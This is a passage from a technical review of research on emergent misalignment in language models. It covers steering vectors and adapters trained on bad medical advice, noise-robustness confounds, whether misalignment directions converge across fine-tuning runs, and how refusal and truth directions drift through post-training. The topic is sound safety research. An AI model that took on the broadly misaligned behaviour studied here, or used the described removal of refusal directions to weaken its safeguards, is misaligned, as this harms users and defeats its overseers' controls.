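For the second comparison, the researchers replaced each steering vector, and both matrices of each adapter, with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $x$ is the original and $y$ is the perpendicular noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's in all three setups and at every noise level. A result at a single noise level would have been weaker evidence, because Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that the size of the disturbance often matters much more than the choice of curvature measure.

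But the noise may not have been equally large for both solutions. The square-root factor makes sense only if $y$ is as long as $x$, in which case longer vectors receive more noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a vector of length 10 receives noise of length 2, and one of length 15 receives noise of length 3.

The effect on the loss follows from a second-order approximation. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small displacement $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Averaged over random directions, this becomes

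$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\|x\|^2\,\bar{\kappa}$$

where $\bar{\kappa}$ is the average curvature, the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$ divided by their number. The norm enters squared. Suppose that the two solutions lie in equally curved regions, with $\bar{\kappa} = 0.02$, and that the narrow one is one and a half times as long:

| Solution | Norm | Noise length at ε = 0.2 | Rise in loss |
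|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Narrow, noise in proportion to its own norm | 15 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Narrow, same noise as the general solution | 15 | 2 | 0.04 |

In this invented example, the narrow solution's loss rises 2.25 times as much as the general solution's, even though the loss around it is no more sharply curved. If an experiment with the same norms found rises of 0.04 for the general solution and 0.12 for the narrow one, norm would account for a factor of 2.25 and curvature for the remaining factor of 1.33. If the narrow solution had twice the general solution's norm, norm alone would produce a factor of four. The narrow solutions tended to have larger optimal norms, so if the vectors and adapters in the noise test differed in the same way, some of the reported gap is probably due to norm.

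This also means that the general direction's robustness may result from its efficiency. If the general direction is better at changing the model's output, training can use a shorter vector. A shorter vector receives less noise under this formula, so its loss rises less.

The formula also shortens $x$ slightly, which could add to the gap. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the factor $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ is about 0.98, so a vector of length 15 loses 0.3. The penalty keeps the narrow solution away from a minimum of the medical loss, where such a small change would hardly matter, and the loss may still be falling as the vector gets longer. If it falls by 0.1 per unit of length, the shortening alone raises it by 0.03, a third of the 0.09 in the table.

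One could remove the confound by adding noise of the same length to both solutions, or by dividing each rise in loss by the squared norm. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a similar precaution for models with different amounts of pretraining. The noise in each layer is roughly proportional to the size of that layer's weights, but its magnitude is the same for all the models compared.

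The value of $\varepsilon$ also means something different for an adapter than for a steering vector. An adapter's effect depends on the product $BA$, and the formula disturbs both factors:

$$B'A' = (1-\varepsilon^2)\,BA + \text{noise terms}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a steering vector keeps a cosine of 0.8 with the original, but the product in a rank-1 adapter keeps only about 0.64. The curves therefore can't show whether steering vectors or adapters are sturdier, though this difference doesn't bias the comparison between a general and a narrow adapter of the same rank.

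A better fit can also make a solution look more robust. In a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference in their scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. This is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9, so the same noise raises the loss less than half as much at the higher probability. Similarly, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that once a classifier gets every training example right, simply scaling up its outputs makes its solution look flatter. Small differences in fit have only a slight effect. The curvature changes by about 5 percent between probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, so fit is probably a smaller worry than the effect of the norm.

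### The objection that flatness depends on parametrisation

A solution that tolerates noise lies in a flat part of the loss, but a well-known objection to drawing strong conclusions from flatness is that two networks that behave identically can differ enormously in it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks whose units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss, and a suitable $\alpha$ makes the solution as sharp as one likes.

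A LoRA adapter has the same freedom, because $(\alpha B)(A/\alpha) = BA$. In the smallest case, $B$ and $A$ are single numbers $b$ and $a$. If the loss is $(ba - 1)^2$, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product and zero loss. Adding noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each number raises the loss by about 0.02 for the first pair and about 1.0 for the second. If the noise is instead 10 percent of each number's own size, the loss rises by about 0.02 for both pairs.

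Making the noise proportional to the weights therefore avoids this form of the objection. *ASAM* (2021) proves that a measure called adaptive sharpness keeps the same value after any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged, and Andriushchenko and colleagues also conclude that the criticism by Dinh and colleagues does not apply to it. Adaptive sharpness scales the noise to each individual weight, while the formula in the medical-advice experiment scales it to a whole vector or matrix. This is enough for a rank-1 adapter, because the only possible rescaling is by a single factor $\alpha$.

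A rank-32 adapter has more freedom. For any invertible 32 × 32 matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA$$

Multiplying a single column of $B$ by 100 and dividing the matching row of $A$ by 100 would leave the adapter's function unchanged. But $B$ would have a much larger norm, and noise proportional to that norm would swamp its other 31 columns. The same rank-32 solution can therefore look robust or fragile depending on how training happened to split the scale between the two matrices. Cheng and colleagues point out more generally that a measure can be unaffected by rescaling but still be affected by other parameter changes that preserve the function.

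The comparison is cleanest for the steering vectors. Both are added to the same activations of the same frozen model, so they have the same units, and there is no second matrix that could be rescaled to offset a change in a vector's size. Answering the objection therefore doesn't require proportional noise here, and noise of equal length would avoid the confound with norm. For the adapters, one could add noise of equal size directly to the product $BA$, which stays the same however it is split into $B$ and $A$.

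Dinh and colleagues also argue more broadly that changing any model's coordinates can reshape the loss around its solutions, so flatness has no meaning until the coordinates are specified. This matters more for treating robustness as a property of the concept of misalignment, regardless of how it is stored, than for asking which solution training prefers. Gradient descent itself depends on the coordinates, so the second question already assumes a choice of them.

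Robustness to noise is also not the same as good performance on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatness predicted performance poorly in several settings, including fine-tuned image and text models, and that sharper solutions sometimes did better on unfamiliar data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) presents synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. Even if the general solution is flatter, its flatness would not explain why it extends from medicine to other subjects.

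### Removing the penalty

The reversion test removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

Some movement was to be expected. At a minimum of the combined loss, the pull of the task and the pull of the penalty balance:

$$\nabla L_{\text{task}} = -\lambda\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

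If the right-hand side is not zero, the task loss still has a slope at the narrow solution, and the model starts to move as soon as $\lambda$ is zero. The equation doesn't determine where the model ends up, so it could have settled into another narrow solution that fits the medical data better.

This reversion is the best reply to the commenter's objection. A penalty can explain why a solution fits worse while the penalty applies. Without it, training could improve the fit in any way, including a narrow one, and it still led to broad misalignment. So the narrow model could not simply make up the worse fit with further training. A better narrow solution may still exist that training can't reach from that starting point. Another commenter asked whether a ridge of high loss separates the two solutions. The reversion suggests that at least one route between them has no ridge high enough to stop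 training, though the route's exact shape is unknown.

The researchers illustrate the return by plotting the steering vectors' paths through training on three principal components, the axes along which the vectors varied most. A stronger penalty mainly suppressed movement along the first axis, and when the penalty was removed, the path turned back towards the general solution. The researchers warn against calling the first axis "general misalignment". The three axes contain 79 percent of the variance, but a vector rebuilt from them alone did not reproduce the misaligned behaviour. The remaining 21 percent of the variance corresponds to about 46 percent of the typical distance from the average, since $\sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.46$, so two vectors that nearly meet in such a plot could still be some way apart. The return of broad misbehaviour is therefore better evidence of reversion than the shape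 of the path.

The experiment shows which solution training moves toward when the only data are bad medical advice. It does not show that a general direction keeps its angle when the model is later fine-tuned on something different. Testing that would require training one model with a general direction and another with a narrow one on unrelated data, then finding each direction again. The reversion test was not neutral, because it trained the narrow solution further on data that the general solution already fitted better.

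The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the KL penalty to a general solution and continuing training until the model eventually became narrow. They did not find this surprising, because adding the penalty pushes hard against the general solution, while removing it only takes away a constraint. That difference matters for what training does by default. But the general solution also changed when the loss did, so its generality alone was not enough to keep it stable.

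## Whether separate fine-tuning runs arrive at the same direction

In the reversion test, narrow models returned to the general solution while training on one dataset. If the general direction is a strong attractor, models trained on other harmful data or with another random seed should also end near it. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial values of the trained parameters. The directions from two runs can be compared by the angle between them or by their effects on behaviour, and they can be close by one measure but not the other.

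### One direction removed from several models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different narrow datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model as a difference of means. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that these directions had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four of the model's 48 layers.

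Later papers disagree about which activations went into the difference. Nadaf describes a contrast between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, while *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference of means over the fine-tuned model's own activations. The first contrast would also pick up any change of style, such as shorter answers, so the directions from two models could match because of style rather than misalignment.

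Removing the direction tests whether it matters for behaviour. While the model runs, one subtracts from each activation its component along the unit vector $\hat d$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Removing the toy truth direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (5, 7) leaves (−0.16, 0.12) and lowers the score from 8.6 to zero. According to Nadaf, removing the layer-24 direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing it at layer 24 alone left 4 percent, perhaps because later layers added it back. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data with different adapter set-ups eliminated 90 percent and 78 percent of their misalignment.

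These reductions of 90 and 78 percent don't measure how similar the directions are. Suppose a second model misbehaves along a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with the removed one. Removal leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the activation's strength along the second model's direction. If misbehaviour appears only above a certain strength, this 64 percent drop could stop nearly all of it.

In a separate check, Nadaf compared three published models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. After he removed a common component, the similarity between the shifts in their activations was 0.90. Random adapters put through the same procedure gave 0.11, a better baseline than the 0.014 expected of random vectors. The study is a single-author preprint, and its three models share one base model.

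Separate fine-tuning runs may also rely on the same parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas random picks would share about 0.001 heads on average. Restoring the original output of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medicine, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. When random heads in the same layers were restored instead, the rates were 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 percent.

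Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another recovered between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. This test used only nine prompts. Computing all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model, also probably made the directions, and so the rankings, more alike.

### Training data in a different format

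Li and colleagues found that the agreement between directions depends heavily on the form of the training data. They extracted directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content, so that bad medical advice, for instance, became a function that returns the same wrong answer.

| Base model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
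|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same kind of advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, such as a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, gives nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on a medical dataset when both are written as ordinary conversation, even though the subjects have little in common. The directions no longer agree when the aesthetic preferences are rewritten as code.

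Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain the low values. Under the correction for split-half reliability, noise could reduce a true cosine of 0.8 to a magnitude of 0.04 only if it shrank the cosine by about 95 percent. An insecure-code direction that noisy could hardly have reached a cosine of 0.37 with the financial direction, as it did at one layer. A better explanation may be that the extracted direction mixes misalignment with format. If a model trained on code gives code-like bad answers, its difference of means includes whatever separates code from prose. For example, a direction made up of a shared misalignment component of length 3 and a perpendicular code component of length 6 would have a cosine of only 0.45 with the pure misalignment direction.

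Such mixing would not explain the results of the removal test. Removing the medical Olmo model's own direction from its activations lowered its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that a convergent direction may not exist in all settings. Their comparison doesn't include removing a random direction, which would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model at all. Even so, the 0.8 figure comes from models trained on conversational data and can't be assumed to hold for emergent misalignment in general.

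### A search for other minima

Zhang and colleagues looked for a run that stayed better aligned by trying two kinds of step-size schedule on the same financial advice. One group of runs warmed up for 5, 30 or 80 of about 300 training steps, then lowered the step size along a cosine curve, with or without restarts that raised it again. Another group cycled the step size up and down in three different patterns. Larger steps might carry a model out of one minimum and into another.

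Some runs scored higher on alignment than runs with a higher training loss. On questions designed to draw out harmful answers, the largest such gap was 14.4 points out of 100 with 24 questions and 1.5 points with 320. On general user questions, the largest gap fell from 9.9 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200.

The absolute scores are more informative. The runs averaged about 18 out of 100 for alignment on the harmful questions and 34 on the general ones. Even with a gap of 14 points, the better run's misalignment would still have been far from narrow. Runs with lower loss also had lower alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.84 across runs on the 320 questions. The runs seem to have moved different distances along a similar path, though scores alone can't show that their internal directions agreed.

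Training with a KL penalty produced narrow solutions for medical advice, so failing to find one for the financial data by changing the schedule does not show that those data have only one minimum. The schedules changed how training proceeded, but the starting model and the training data stayed the same.

### Which questions move with the training data

Zhang and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, on prompt tokens only. They found the principal components of the shifts on training prompts and used them to rebuild the shift on each evaluation prompt. With 128 components, the rebuilt and actual shifts at the last prompt token had a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. In this model's 5,120-dimensional space, 128 random directions would typically give about 0.16. The shifts on new questions therefore lie largely in the subspace spanned by these components, but a 128-dimensional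 subspace can contain much more than one general direction. The comparison is also between prompts within a run, so it does not show that a second run would shift activations the same way.

The agreement was stronger for evaluation prompts whose activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32, this overlap accounted for 84 percent of the variation in agreement when measured at the last token, but only 25 percent when averaged over all prompt tokens. Li and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to questions that lay closer to the average training prompt in the original model. The mean rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73 across 12 settings. They grouped questions and show the best layer for each setting, so the relation is probably weaker for single questions.

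Activations from before fine-tuning can also directly predict how harmless a model's answers will be afterward. Zhang and colleagues projected each question's activation onto 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned model's answers from those projections. On questions left out of the fit, the linear model explained 39 to 52 percent of the variation in scores for models trained on financial advice and 22 to 38 percent for one trained on insecure code. It had no predictive power when they shuffled the scores.

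So the original model partly determines where misalignment will appear. This partly supports a shared origin, but activations also encode a question's subject, and some subjects give more opportunity for harm than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model from another family as a control. If its activations predicted the scores equally well, the result would have little to do with the particular directions in the model being fine-tuned.

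### The same task learned from five seeds

Vectors trained for the same task can differ a great deal. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies models that piece together information scattered through their fine-tuning data. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to predict the outputs of a function known only by a random six-letter codename, and was then tested on whether it could describe the function in words or code. A trained steering vector, added only at the codename, was enough for the model to do this.

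Five separate training runs for the same function produced vectors with "appreciably low" cosine similarity to one another. The trained vectors were also very different from the obvious guess, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. Adding that obvious vector also worked well in early layers.

The direction varies much less within a single run. For several tasks, the same researchers trained a LoRA adapter at one layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. An adapter can therefore learn one direction and apply it to training text and unrelated text alike, even if another run would learn a different one.

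Part of the difference between seeds may be left over from the start of training. Each steering vector began as a random vector of length 1, and the researchers used no weight decay, which would have shrunk unused components. Suppose every run adds the same useful vector, of length $\ell$, to its own random start. Random starts are nearly perpendicular in a large space, so the cosine between two finished vectors is about

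$$\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+1}$$

Two runs could learn the same thing and still end with a low cosine if each vector also contains what remains of its random starting point. If these random parts have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to the useful part, the cosine is 0.2 when the useful part has length 0.5, 0.5 when it has length 1, and 0.9 when it has length 3. A standard LoRA adapter adds nothing at first, so it doesn't carry such a random vector into its output.

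### How many vectors can have one effect

A leftover component is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express this with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that gives the change in the model's output scores for a small change in an activation. If $v_0$ is a vector with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v+v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

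so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, to a first approximation. Suppose activations had three entries and later layers used only the first. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0) would change the output identically, although their cosine is −0.8.

Vectors at right angles to each other can still affect a model's output through the same useful direction. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so as many as 100 such vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with that direction. Each would push the output the same way if it were long enough and its other components had little effect.

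Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores of the model's text by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either produced trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

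Those trait scores are a coarse measure of effect. For formality in the Qwen model, the steering vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. The two vectors therefore affected the model differently, even though a formality classifier hardly distinguished them. Two vectors will also get similar trait scores if neither changes the trait much, which may be why nearly opposite sentiment vectors seemed equivalent. The experiment is better evidence that many vectors can produce the same measured behaviour than that those vectors are exactly equivalent.

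Later layers can also make different vectors more similar. Nadaf reports that in the convergent-directions study, the vector written by a rank-1 adapter had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction, but by layer 40 the downstream differences had a cosine of 0.42. The same direction can therefore appear in different models' activations even if their adapters write different vectors. The five function vectors might likewise agree more a few layers after they were added.

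### Convergence and stability

Convergence of the misalignment directions supports the view that ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice has a common endpoint, at least for one base model and data in a similar format. It is weaker evidence that the endpoint is an attractor, because runs that start from the same place can end close together even if the endpoint pulls them only weakly. Testing that pull requires different starting points, as in the reversion test, which released models from narrow solutions.

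The shared base model may also supply part of the direction. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from a misaligned fine-tuned model as it generated text eliminated 36 percent of its misalignment (confidence interval 17 to 52 percent), while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of what the fine-tuned models share was therefore present before their runs began, so agreement between them is less surprising.

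These results don't yet show whether separate runs agree more on general directions than on narrow ones. Learning a function attached to one codename is a narrow task, and its vectors varied between seeds, but those runs also differed from the misalignment runs in the starting vector, the layer and how the direction was measured. A fair comparison would train general and narrow medical-advice vectors from several seeds at the same layer, with starting vectors of the same length, and measure the cosine similarity between seeds for each kind, both at that layer and at later ones. If the narrow vectors agreed just as well, convergence would not explain why the general solution is more stable. Even a direction that every run reaches could be lost in later training.

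## Truthfulness persists through post-training while refusal changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Du and colleagues compared two directions before and after this process. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same, and the base model's version worked in the assistant without adjustment. The direction that makes a model refuse requests changed, and the base model's version had little effect on the assistant. Both directions are broad, so breadth doesn't explain the difference.

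### How the researchers found the two directions

Du and colleagues worked mainly with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a Tulu 3 model that another group made by supervised fine-tuning of the same base. Meta did not build Instruct on top of the Tulu 3 model, although Du and colleagues describe that model as an intermediate stage. A difference between the two may therefore come from their training data as well as from the extra stages that only Instruct went through. The researchers repeated the truth tests on Mistral-7B and the refusal tests on Gemma-2-9B and the very small Qwen1.5-0.5B.

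Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on two sets of inputs. For truth, the sets were true and false statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and the researchers took the activation at the last token in layer 12. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which means running the model on a false statement, replacing one activation with the matching one from a true statement, and looking for where the swap moves the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

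For refusal, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, computed a candidate direction at every layer and token position, and kept the most effective one. The best layer was 11 in all three Llama models, but the best token position differed. It was fourth from the end in the base model, second from the end in the supervised model, and last in Instruct.

Du and colleagues plot the cosines between models as heat maps. They describe the cosines for truth as high among all three models, and those for refusal as very low between the base model and either of the other two.

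### Truth probes and truth steering

To test transfer, the researchers trained each truth probe on five sets of statements and applied it to a sixth. They trained one probe on the base model's activations and another on Instruct's, then compared how well the two classified Instruct's activations. They also steered Instruct with each model's truth direction to flip its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

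| Test statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

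The steering effect is the share of the possible change that steering achieves. Let $P$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on a set of false statements, and $\tilde P$ the same quantity after steering. The effect is then

$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

If the score for false statements starts at −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. An effect of 1 would mean the model became certain that every false statement was true.

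On average, the base probe is slightly more accurate than Instruct's own, at 93.2 against 92.7 percent, but this doesn't mean that the base model has a better truth direction. Each probe is tested on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on and has learned some accidental features of the other five sets, so differences of a few points either way are expected. Accuracy is also a stricter test than AUC because it depends on the cut-off too, and the formula Du and colleagues give has no separate offset for each model.

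The base probe correctly classified only 81.06 percent of the statements about cities in the base model, but 95.91 percent in Instruct. Post-training seems to have separated these true and false statements more cleanly along a direction that already existed. On the other sets, the base probe's accuracy was about the same in both models or a few points higher in Instruct.

Mistral-7B gave similar results, with steering effects that differed by at most 0.02 between the base model's direction and the post-trained model's own. The researchers left the supervised version of Mistral out of the probe test because its probes did no better than guessing. The cosine, probe and steering results all suggest that the truth direction persists through post-training, at least for short, unambiguous statements.

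Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and also develops new ones. When they copied whole activations between models during causal tracing, activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed.

### Adding refusal to harmless requests

A useful refusal direction should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer, so the researchers added the direction to the activations while the model responded to 100 harmless requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

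| Llama model | No vector added | Own direction | Supervised model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 | 0.59 | not tested | same as own |
| Supervised | 0.01 | 1.00 | same as own | 0.85 |
| Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The base direction raised refusals in Instruct from zero to only 8 percent. In Gemma-2-9B, the finished model's own direction produced refusals on 75 percent of harmless requests, while the base direction produced them on 9 percent. In Qwen1.5-0.5B, the figures were 68 and 27 percent.

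The supervised model's refusal direction worked almost perfectly in Instruct, even though neither model descends from the other. Two groups trained the same base model on different data and got refusal directions that are interchangeable in this test. Misalignment directions from separate fine-tuning runs agree in a similar way.

The 0.85 is odd because the base direction has a very low cosine with the supervised model's own direction, yet adding it made that model refuse most harmless requests, and more often than the base model did. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model is easily pushed into refusing, and that a later stage of Instruct's training, direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), reduced this tendency. This is possible, but the two models also differ in their training data. Adding a random vector of the same length would have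 been a useful control. If it also produced many refusals, the 0.85 would reflect how easily the supervised model refuses when disturbed, and would be weak evidence about the base direction.

A base vector that overlaps only slightly with a later model's refusal direction can also trigger refusal. Suppose the vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal directions of both later models, so that adding it moves an activation 1 unit along each. If the supervised model starts refusing after 1 unit and Instruct only after 5, the vector triggers refusal in the supervised model but not in Instruct. The results would then differ because the models have different thresholds, even though the direction had drifted equally in both.

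Vector length could also have affected the 0.08, because the researchers added each difference of means at its original length. A base model that barely separates the two kinds of request would yield a short vector, which might be too weak to work in Instruct. Scaling the vectors, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, would rule out this explanation.

The difference in token positions can't fully explain why the base direction transfers poorly. In Llama, the base and Instruct directions come from different tokens, whose activations can hold different information. But in Gemma and Qwen, both directions come from the last token of the same layer, and the base direction still transfers poorly. The prompt format remains a possible cause, because the post-trained models used their official chat templates while the researchers had to write templates for the base models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*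 (2026) extends the comparison of base and post-trained refusal directions to more training methods, measures it across layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and adds resampling checks.

### Ten epochs of ordinary instruction tuning

A cleaner test of drift starts from a model that already refuses reliably. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several points during training, they recomputed the refusal direction at the last token and measured its cosine similarity with the original at every layer.

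The direction drifted in all three models, most during the first epoch and only slightly during the last five. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models and was larger in the middle layers in Qwen, but it was strong near the output in every model. The researchers attribute the early movement to large updates caused by the high loss at the start of training.

Sampling noise probably explains little of the change in the refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal directions computed from 100 random subsets of the prompts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with a fixed reference direction, and the lowest was 0.90. Refusal is evidently one of the easier directions to estimate, as long as the type of prompt stays the same.

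To reduce the drift, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\,r_l\cdot x_{l,j} - r_l\cdot x^{0}_{l,j}\,\right|$$

Here $r_l$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, $x_{l,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of the training answer, and $x^0_{l,j}$ is the activation at the same layer and token in the original model. The penalty discourages changes in each activation's score along the old direction but doesn't restrict changes perpendicular to it. In the two-number example, moving an activation from (5, 7) to (5.8, 6.4) adds no penalty, because both points score 8.6 along (0.6, 0.8).

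With the penalty, the final cosines were closer to 1, especially in the deeper layers. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to grade replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). These are the averages for Llama 2, along with its accuracy on new reasoning problems:

| Training of Llama 2 | Harmfulness of replies | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 41.6% |
| Ordinary tuning | 3.33 | 66.0% |
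| Light penalty throughout | 2.06 | 66.2% |
| Strong penalty first, then ordinary tuning | 1.39 | 66.4% |

The model learned to reason equally well with less drift, so some of the drift was not needed to learn the task. A strong penalty throughout training reduced the gain in reasoning, which suggests that learning the task relies partly on movement along the old direction. Much of the drift still looks like a side effect of large early updates.

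The result in the last row differs from the reversion test on medical advice, where the narrow solution did not last once the penalty was removed. Here the researchers removed the strong penalty after a few epochs, tuned normally for ten more, and found less drift than with a light penalty applied throughout. If the reasoning data had kept shifting the refusal direction throughout training, most of the drift should have returned. The amount of drift therefore seems to depend on how training begins. This early phase is not always short, however, since Qwen2 needed about 16 epochs under the strong penalty and the Llama models needed about four.

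The experiment does not establish that drift causes the loss of refusals, although Du, Fan and colleagues think it is one of the main causes. The penalty acts on the positions of activations and only indirectly on the refusal direction. It could therefore preserve refusals by stopping all activations from shifting together towards the harmless side, which can happen without the refusal direction rotating. The researchers also did not track a second direction through the same runs. The truth direction might have drifted as much as the refusal direction, and then the contrast that Du and colleagues found would not apply to this training.

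### Truth probes after persona fine-tuning and other training

Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to treat false statements as true, so it is a mild test of the truth direction's stability. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a harder test by training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters, many of whom held beliefs now known to be false. For example, their Charles Darwin of 1882 would accept that light travels through an invisible ether.

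For each of 30 personas, they trained a LoRA adapter on 300 questions answered in character. The personas included historical figures and types, fictional characters such as Gandalf, and living people. They fitted a new truth probe on each fine-tuned model, using the same statements and settings as for the original probe. The new probes had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original at layer 30 (an angle of roughly 14 degrees) and classified about 96 percent of statements correctly. For the Darwin persona, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically.

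The models had taken on their roles. Those playing historical characters answered questions about their identity in character 98 percent of the time. But when they stated a false belief from their character's period and a user challenged it, they defended the belief in only 14 percent of cases. Fine-tuning changed what the models said much more than it changed the direction along which they separated true from false.

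Other layers and other kinds of training give a less stable picture:

| Training | Model | Layer | Cosine of truth probes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 0.97 |
| Answers in character | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.82 |
| Deeper character training | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.40 |
| Bad medical advice | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.58 |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen3 8B | 24 | 0.49 |
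| Bad medical advice | Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 0.35 |

The deeper character training starts from a written description of a character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then to describe itself as that character. This training rotated the truth direction by about 66 degrees. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, rotated it by 55 to 70 degrees.

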